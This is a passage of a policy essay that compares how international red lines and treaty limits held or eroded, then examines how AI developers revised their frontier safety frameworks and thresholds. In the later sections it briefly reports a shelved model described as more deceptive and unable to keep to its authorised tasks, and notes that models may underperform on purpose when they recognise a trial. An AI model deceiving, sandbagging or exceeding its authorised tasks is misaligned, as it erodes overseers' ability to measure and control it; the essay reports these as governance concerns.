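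Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results partly support this, because governments that had no part in a dispute do seem to learn from it. But the results also show that this effect weakens when the next dispute is about a different issue, and a ban on chemical weapons in Syria has little in common with a Russian claim to Ukrainian territory. The United States also probably did not yield over Syria in their sense, because Assad was the one who made a concession.

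The timing of Russia's seizure of Crimea has better explanations than Obama's unenforced red line in Syria. Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled Kyiv in February 2014, and Russia already had its Black Sea Fleet in Crimea. The United States had not threatened to fight for Ukraine, which was outside NATO, so Vladimir Putin didn't need Syria as a reason to doubt that it would. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, four years before Obama mentioned a red line. The American strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, which did enforce the line, were not enough to deter Russia from launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

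None of this rules out a smaller effect. Putin may have expected milder sanctions or a more hesitant American president because of what happened in September 2013. Showing that would require Russian records from before the decision to take Crimea, similar to the Argentine remarks about Suez and Rhodesia.

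## What separated the lines that held from those that did not

Credibility is only one of the things that might decide whether a red line holds. The table compares ten declared limits on six features.

| Limit | How clear | Who measured | Who judged a breach | Cost of enforcing | How it could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Syria, 2012–13 | Vague | US intelligence, UN inspectors | US president, then Security Council | Unpopular air strikes | President's word | Gas attacks went on, but most of the stockpile left |
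| Pakistan's bomb, 1985–90 | One disputed word | US intelligence | US president | An ally in the Afghan war | Act of Congress | Unenforced until 1990 |
| Iran's enrichment, 2015 | Exact | UN inspectors | Member governments | Sanctions, risk of war | Negotiation | Iran complied until a year after the US left |
| 150-kiloton test cap | Exact | Foreign seismologists | Each government | Unknown, as Washington only complained | Negotiation | Mostly held |
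| No test explosions, since 1996 | Clear except for tiny tests | Monitoring network, intelligence agencies | Each government | Sanctions, or a return to testing | Any government could resume | Mostly held, apart from India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea later |
| SALT II ceilings | Exact | Satellites | Each government | A faster arms race | President's word | US broke them openly in 1986 |
| ABM Treaty | Disputed for new technology | Satellites | Each government, and the US Senate | A stalled arms treaty | Amendment, or exit on six months' notice | Mostly held until the US left in 2002 |
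| New START ceilings | Exact | Inspectors, then satellites | Each government | Costly new weapons | One extension | Expired in 2026 |
| 1.5°C | Exact number, no agreed method | Climate scientists | Nobody | No penalty exists | Consensus | Became a level to return to |
| CFC phase-out | Exact dates | Governments' reports, air monitoring | The parties together | Low | Two-thirds vote | Tightened, and mostly met |

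No single column sorts the results.

### Testing the explanations

Clarity did not determine which lines held, although the usual advice is to draw clear ones. New START's ceilings were exact but expired anyway, and the 1.5°C limit eroded despite being a clear number. The norm against nuclear testing has largely held, with only North Korea testing since May 1998, even though the treaty it rests on doesn't define an explosion and has never come into force. A study reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) treats Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of that treaty as part of a wider decline in nuclear norms, but Russia has not tested since.

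In Schelling's defence, the norm against nuclear testing is vague only about very small tests. Everyone recognises a full-sized one, and a limit of zero stands out in a way that a limit of 1,550 warheads does not. But his argument doesn't explain why the CFC deadlines mostly held, since they were as arbitrary as any number in the table.

Good verification did not save New START. Inspections and data exchanges worked for years, but they needed Moscow's cooperation, and Moscow withdrew it before the treaty's limits expired. Inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance when Trump left the nuclear agreement. By contrast, outsiders can barely check the ban on tiny nuclear tests, yet nobody has proved a breach. Lebovic points out that even a small chance of detection can deter cheating if a government dislikes risk or values the agreement. But deterrence can't fully explain the testing ban's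 record, because an undetected test would leave the same record as no test.

An independent judge makes a breach harder to deny but doesn't make anyone act on it. The certificates for Pakistan were issued without such a judge, which made a breach easier to deny. In Syria, UN investigators found the government responsible for gas attacks, but Russia vetoed the penalty. The testing moratoria have no independent judge, and each government assesses the others' compliance for itself, yet most have refrained from testing.

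What a government stood to lose by enforcing a red line better explains which lines held. Washington cut off Pakistan after it needed the country less, and attacked Iran once Iran was weaker. *Crossing the Red Line* adds that international law gives a government more to lose if it enforces a line by force. Without an armed attack or the Security Council's approval, a government that bombs to enforce its red line is probably breaking the law itself, and may draw more condemnation than the country it punishes. The target can anticipate this and take the threat less seriously. Sanctions are usually legal, but governments tend to announce red lines against countries they have already sanctioned heavily, so they have little left to threaten. The United States had more to threaten in Algeria's case because the two countries traded substantially. Its 1992 threat of sanctions over a secret reactor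 did much to persuade Algeria to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even so, Bush certified Pakistan again eight months after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, when the United States already had less to lose by enforcing the law. The downsides of punishing a breach also cannot explain why New START expired, since no breach had been confirmed.

The best explanation for which lines held is how much the party bound by the limit wanted what it prohibited, a factor the table doesn't list. Countries with long records of nuclear testing had little to learn from another test, and CFC users found substitutes. But North Korea had a great deal to learn from testing, Assad wanted rebels out of the suburbs of his capital, and nearly every government wants the energy that fossil fuels provide. This explanation is close to Lebovic's view that American arguments about missile numbers and treaty loopholes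 were really about Soviet intentions. Hawks in Washington worried less after Moscow accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and agreed to cut its land-based missiles in 1991, although the structure of its nuclear force had not changed much.

SALT II is the counterexample to the idea that lines hold when governments have little to gain by crossing them. Reagan broke the treaty's ceilings even though the United States gained very little from one more bomber. The idea is also a little too convenient, because it is easy to decide how much a government wanted something after seeing whether it took it.

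### Clear lines and vague ones

Clarity may not decide whether a red line holds, but those who draw one still have to choose how clear to make it. Lebovic warns that a target told exactly where the limit is can "snuggle up" to it, and that the declarer may later have to act mainly to protect its own credibility. In *Thin Red Lines* (2013), an essay from the Israeli research institute INSS, Yoel Guzansky similarly argues that a clear line lets an enemy test the declarer, while a vague one can still deter and leaves the declarer free to choose when and how to respond.

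French nuclear doctrine also favors ambiguity. IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, holds that deterrence "demands some ambiguity", although all eight presidents since 1959 have spoken publicly on the subject. An article in War on the Rocks disagrees about the use of nuclear weapons in war and argues for threats so specific that enemies have no doubt their regimes would end. According to the article, ambiguity might work against much weaker countries but not against a rising great power.

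A public promise to respond can also require action more than once. In *Syria*, Tertrais (2018) was still writing about the dilemma of the red line there in March 2018, a month before the second round of strikes.

Separating the limit from the consequence resolves much of this disagreement. Guzansky's point about keeping the freedom to choose a response supports a vague consequence, while Lebovic's point about "snuggling" supports a vague limit. A declarer can make the limit clear and leave the consequence open, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

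The case for a vague limit is weaker. Iran kept its stock of uranium gas below Netanyahu's line, and the Soviet Union probably tested right up to 150 kilotons, but both were complying. Staying just below a limit is a problem only if the limit is in the wrong place, and making it vague doesn't correct that. Pakistan got within "two screwdriver turns" of a bomb under a vague limit, one that depended on the meaning of "possess".

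A vague red line lets the government that drew it decide whether it has been crossed. This keeps the target uncertain if the government intends to act, and gives the government an excuse if it would rather not. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* argues that red lines work best when the government was already committed to acting. Obama had no such commitment in Syria, whereas few people doubt that France would respond to an attack on its survival, which helps explain why ambiguity suits France.

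### Treaties with a way out

Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which lets a country leave, and some have an escape clause, which lets it suspend some duties temporarily while remaining a member. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found withdrawal clauses in 60 per cent of them. Koremenos (2016), in the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of another sample and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements in that sample, about 6 per cent, had neither clause and no end date. Limits that lapse, as New START's did, are also normal. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, notes that the typical agreement has a finite duration.

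Most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and some also forbid anyone to leave during the first few years. Koremenos and Nau, as summarised in Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, found that notice periods tend to be longer where each member could gain by cheating while the others comply. A year's notice gives the other members a year to prepare, so a country gains less by leaving. Koremenos and Nau also found that the initial ban on leaving tends to last longer where the worry is that a government will later be tempted to go back on its word.

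The Paris Agreement's delays on withdrawal helped keep the first US absence short, though they did not stop the United States from giving notice again later. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but the agreement allowed no notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's wait. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and Joe Biden brought the country back 107 days later.

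New START required only three months' notice to withdraw. According to Finke, even four months would be in the shortest third of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Russia suspended its participation instead of giving notice.

Helfer writes that if a treaty's exit clause makes leaving too easy, members will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will see less point in working to comply. If leaving is too hard, countries refuse to join, or they join and then break the rules when complying becomes more burdensome. Exit is uncommon in practice. Members had withdrawn from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004.

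Governments can also loosen a treaty informally by interpreting an ambiguous word to suit themselves. An agreed procedure for changing its terms ought to make this less tempting, and two cases support the idea. Members of the Montreal Protocol could openly move a date within months, so they had little reason to argue about what the old date meant. By contrast, changing the 1.5°C limit would need consensus, so governments kept the number and changed how they talked about it.

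The ABM Treaty shows that an agreed exit does not always prevent quiet redefinition. Reagan could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but his lawyers reinterpreted the text instead, because withdrawal would have freed the Soviet Union from the treaty as well. A government is likely to use an agreed exit only if it has fewer drawbacks than redefining the commitment.

A built-in way to relax a commitment can also invite abuse. From 1947, the main world trade agreement let a country raise emergency barriers against imports, and expected it to compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Governments used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation eventually played almost no part. The system that replaced it relied more on setting conditions for emergency barriers. Other countries could challenge a barrier before a tribunal if they thought it broke those conditions,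 as they did after the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Helfer cites two studies of how they use this power. Democracies with strong courts are the most likely to use it, and they generally say which rights they are suspending and for how long. Autocracies violate more rights during declared emergencies, including rights the treaties never allow governments to suspend.

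Exceptions seem to work best when someone other than the party claiming them can reject the claim. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide were generous, but specialists reviewed every request, and the exemptions shrank.

### Telling revision from erosion

Some limits ought to change when people learn something about the danger or the burden of avoiding it. This kind of revision differs from erosion, which happens because the limit has become inconvenient. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a government that wants to loosen a limit will usually say that it has new evidence.

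The table applies four questions to five changes: whether anyone announced the change, whether it came before or after the line was reached, who gained from it, and whether an outside body agreed to it.

| Change | Announced? | Before or after? | Who gained? | Outside agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996 | Yes | Before | The public, and makers of substitutes | Yes, from expert panels |
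| Lower US estimates of Soviet test yields, 1977 | Partly, as the formula stayed secret | After | Moscow, and Americans who wanted a test ban | Yes, from later measurements |
| Broad reading of the ABM Treaty, 1985 | Yes, on television | Before | Reagan's missile defence programme | No, the Senate resisted |
| Narrow reading of "possess" for Pakistan, 1985–89 | No | As Pakistan came close | Reagan's and Bush's foreign policy | None sought |
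| New UN yardstick for the emissions gap, 2026 | Yes, with both figures | Before 1.5°C, but after the old pathway had closed | Governments that had cut too little | Not from the governments at Antalya |

The CFC decision passes easily and the Pakistani certificates fail. The 1977 correction looks suspicious on the first three questions but was still right, so counting the favorable answers would be a mistake. Outside agreement deserves the most weight, but it can take a long time. In this case, the two superpowers did not measure explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

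When a measure changes for a good reason, as the emissions gap measure did, publishing the old figure beside the new one shows readers how much of the improvement is real. Another useful check is whether the same kind of evidence, pointing the other way, would have made the limit stricter, as it clearly did for CFCs.

Revising a threat is riskier than revising a shared target, even when the revision is honest. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting lines damaged the credibility of the governments that drew them. An adversary can't easily tell whether a government has reconsidered its limit or backed down. Members of a treaty with scheduled reviews expect the numbers to change, so they infer less about anyone's resolve when that happens.

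### The limits of the comparison

Ten cases can disprove a simple rule, such as "clear lines hold", but they are too few to establish a better one. The six features in the first table would have 64 possible combinations even if each could take only two values. The cases also aren't independent, because the same two governments made four of the agreements.

Failed red lines are also better remembered than successful ones, which distorts the sample. People remember Syria because the threat failed so publicly. A red line that an adversary never considered crossing gives historians little to write about, and Nicholas Miller's work on sanctions suggests that many successes may be like this. *Crossing the Red Line* describes a related problem. When a government gives up weapons on demand, others can see that it complied, but when it merely refrains from using them, the threat may not be the reason.

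Finally, "held" means different things in different rows. A government can fail to enforce a threat, miss a shared target or abandon a limit it set for itself. These failures may have different causes, but the table has too few cases of each kind to tell those causes apart.

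## How AI developers have revised their own thresholds

AI companies that publish frontier safety frameworks must carry out their own promises, as Upton had to when it promised to switch off its own pumps, and they can also rewrite those promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023.

Most changes AI companies have made to their conditions for stopping have loosened them, although the companies have also added thresholds and now publish more about the risks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. By then it had withdrawn its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

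### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used AI safety levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50 per cent on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. ASL-3 required stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced these measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

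Anthropic's policy included a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. The company designed its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, and planned to run them after every fourfold increase. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning level would be 100. A model that passed at 99 would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

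Anthropic also stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The company could relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Later versions kept this rule. No regulator or other outside body has had to agree to a revision.

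### Changes shortly before the first test

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" capability in biology that July. The table lists the main revisions and where models stood at the time.

| Revision | Main change | Effect | Where models stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Written arguments replace fixed tests | Loosened | Below ASL-3, by Anthropic's account |
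| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Tightened | Below it |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Two months before ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No more persuasion category, and a new clause about rivals | Loosened | Three months before "High" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers skilled insiders | Loosened | Eight days before ASL-3 |
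| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened | Below it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause | Loosened, with more reporting | Close to the lower AI research threshold |
| Anthropic, April and July 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold | Clarified, mostly making it harder to reach | Months before Anthropic declared it met |

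In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold, and instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough below it. According to the change log in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new dangers or give a warning too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one with confidence, and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

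Anthropic had already broken some of these rules in small ways. It disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and that those in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better.

These reasons are mostly good, since a bad test can give false comfort. But outsiders can tell much more easily when a model fails a fixed test than when a company's argument for safety fails.

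The May 2025 change is harder to accept. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also excluded theft by any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past its safeguards to make weapons, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

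That argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it eight days before applying the standard, when a company that couldn't meet the standard would have had a strong reason to make the same change.

### Rivals become a reason to loosen

Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out rivals' conduct as an excuse, but its second version partly allowed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace an "escape clause" to that second version. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become and press the US government to regulate them.

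OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the company's first framework, from December 2023, as limiting the development and release of models according to their risk. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was above "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version the company could release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

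The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so allowing "high risk" models is a smaller change than it sounds. The clause about rivals was new. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group reviews changes and the company's leadership decides on them, with oversight from a board committee.

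One critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that pursue the wrong goals while OpenAI uses them internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. The company planned to deal with it through terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Its four kinds of risk include "harmful manipulation", a category related to persuasion, probably because the EU's code of practice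 names the same four. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, by contrast added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. It stated that its framework would effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is true, but developers can also use it as a reason to do less.

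Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that developers could collectively weaken their standards if they measure risk relative to one another. For example, if each developer promises to stop at a certain threshold unless another continues past it, one developer that continues releases all the others from their promises.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could pass OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.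 Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In 2025 it listed cyber attacks as a serious concern but put off choosing a threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category without setting one, although it still tests for these abilities.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

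Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

Williams and Freund report that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. American presidents had a similar incentive when they certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear bomb.

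Signs of this difficulty appeared just before the rewrite. The 2025 policy had a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had brought the risk from models with the wrong goals down to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite removed this threshold, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

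Anthropic did not drop the work, however. It had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The new policy went further and required a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models the company uses only internally. The reports must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the policy's thresholds had changed since the previous report.

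The rewrite also introduced a public list of nonbinding safety goals, at least one of which Anthropic has met early. The company aimed, by January 2027, to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It completed this goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think the old promise was useful because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They expect less of both when a report calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the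 reporting, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic publishes change logs and reasons for its revisions, which makes them easier to judge than most, but it did not explain in the February rewrite why it had dropped the cyber category.

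With the rewrite, Anthropic openly withdrew a promise, which is better than quietly reinterpreting it. Its argument about rivals is also reasonable. But the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it expected the limits to become binding within a year or two and adopted them anyway.

### What counts as doubling

After February, Anthropic kept one threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous, because doubling what researchers get done doesn't necessarily double the resulting progress.

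In April the company clarified that it meant progress. If AI normally advances by a factor of nine in a year, meeting the threshold would take two years' progress in one year, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic also clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its usual pace, but AI restored the usual pace. AI would then have tripled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold under the July text. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may stay steady. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

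These changes fit the danger Anthropic describes, but they also mean AI can do more of the research before the threshold counts as crossed. One part of the July text has the opposite effect, because it lets the company act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. The earlier text applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The new text applies to models that can replace a world-leading specialist, which is a more demanding condition, but the damage now only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19.

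### The threshold is met

On 10 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on existing models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

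Under the 2025 policy, a model that caused this kind of acceleration would have needed security that could stop governments from stealing it, and Anthropic had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying it. In the July 2026 version, that level of security is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and publish Risk Reports, with outside review if it removes important information from the public version. It must delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals can show they are controlling the danger.

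The comparison is inexact because the 2025 requirement applied to particular models, while the November announcement was about the company's rate of progress. The announcement somewhat supports Anthropic's argument about incentives. The company declared a threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it, and might have been slower to do so if a pause had followed.

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) covered it the next day. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also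 cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI development to go faster. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of agreement on what the company should have done.

### Decisions to hold back

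Developers have also held models back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays an account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

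On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei (2026) presents these steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In April the company had clarified that it could pause even where its policy didn't require it. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so the delay had not become a rule.

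Anthropic lost time in a close race, so the delay was more than symbolic. But it may do little to reduce the danger, because smaller-scale research continued and rivals did not stop. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026).

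## How far the precedents apply to AI

Anthropic's delay may achieve little while its rivals carry on. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs would also have achieved little by itself, since other companies could have made them instead. The promise mattered because the Montreal Protocol already limited those companies too, whereas no treaty limits AI developers in this way.

Whether such a treaty would hold depends partly on how closely AI resembles what governments have limited before. Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, but in most other respects it looks more like uranium enrichment or fossil fuels.

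### Measuring and checking

Computing power is the easiest thing to count, because leading models need large data centres and outsiders can estimate how many operations went into training them. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* used outside estimates to place the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below that line. A limit on training operations would be exact and arbitrary, like the ceilings on missiles.

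But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Finke points out that models would keep improving under a fixed cap, because training data and methods improve. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, had a similar flaw. It froze the number of missile launchers but let each missile carry more warheads.

Measuring the dangerous ability itself is harder. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols relevant to biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the pattern may be noise. A model may also recognise that it is in a trial and do worse than it could. Seismologists could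 correct for the rock under Kazakhstan because it stayed the same from one explosion to the next, but a model's underperformance may change from one trial to another.

The closest thing to an arms inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic gave it a high level of access. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

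Nuclear inspectors, like AI evaluators such as METR, need permission to inspect and keep some information secret. But the inspectors could publish the weight of Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, while readers of METR's assessment have to take much of it on trust.

### Producers and substitutes

The best reason to think the Montreal Protocol is relevant to AI is probably that governments would have few companies to watch, most of them in the United States and China. But other countries have less leverage than the Protocol's members had. Those members could refuse to buy refrigerators made with CFCs, so manufacturers had to change the product. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes an argument that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra paperwork only where the law requires it. It also cites the opposite view, that the EU's code of practice requires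 changes to the model itself, and that separate versions would cost so much that companies will follow the code worldwide.

The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, which other chemicals or even water could provide. Some AI customers could likewise do without the dangerous abilities, since a hospital doesn't need a model that helps with hacking. But many customers pay for models that write software, and the same ability speeds up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote a scientist at a leading company as saying that a model really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). Uranium enrichment has the same problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel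 and bomb material.

A deadline might still create a market for safer substitutes, as the deadlines for phasing out CFCs did. Finke describes research on AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, but adds that many people in the field treat these as out of reach.

### The cost of stopping and where to stop

Nuclear testing moratoria held best among countries with little left to learn from a test. AI developers, by contrast, expect to learn a great deal from their next model. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that these companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which makes it expensive to hold a model back.

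AI developers would each lose less by stopping together than by stopping alone, because none would fall behind the others. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that is right, a long pause by American companies alone could erase the lead.

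They would also need to agree where to stop. Schelling would have looked for a boundary that everyone recognises. One candidate is in a statement from a scientists' dialogue in Beijing, which said that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This boundary is less clear than a ban on all nuclear explosions, because AI already writes code that goes into later models, and a person can approve a change without understanding it.

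Field's interviewees disagreed about whether a sharper boundary exists. One expected progress to be "much more gradual" than the usual picture of a sudden breakthrough. Another thought there was a real step, when a model can judge its own answers well enough that research no longer has to wait for people. A step like that would be a good place for a red line, but outsiders might not notice a company crossing it, just as they can miss a very small nuclear test.

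### Thirteen doublings

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their limits at least every four years. For AI, that would be a very long time.

METR tracks the length of software task that AI can do, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Four years is 48 months, so one review cycle would span

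48 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 13.3 doublings, and 2^13.3 ≈ 10,000.

The best public models now reach about 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work. This shows that a panel reporting every four years could miss almost everything it was set up to notice. It is not a forecast, because trends like this rarely continue for so long.

The multiple also exaggerates how far ability would grow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, each doubling in length added a roughly equal amount of difficulty, so the four-year cycle amounts to about 13 such steps.

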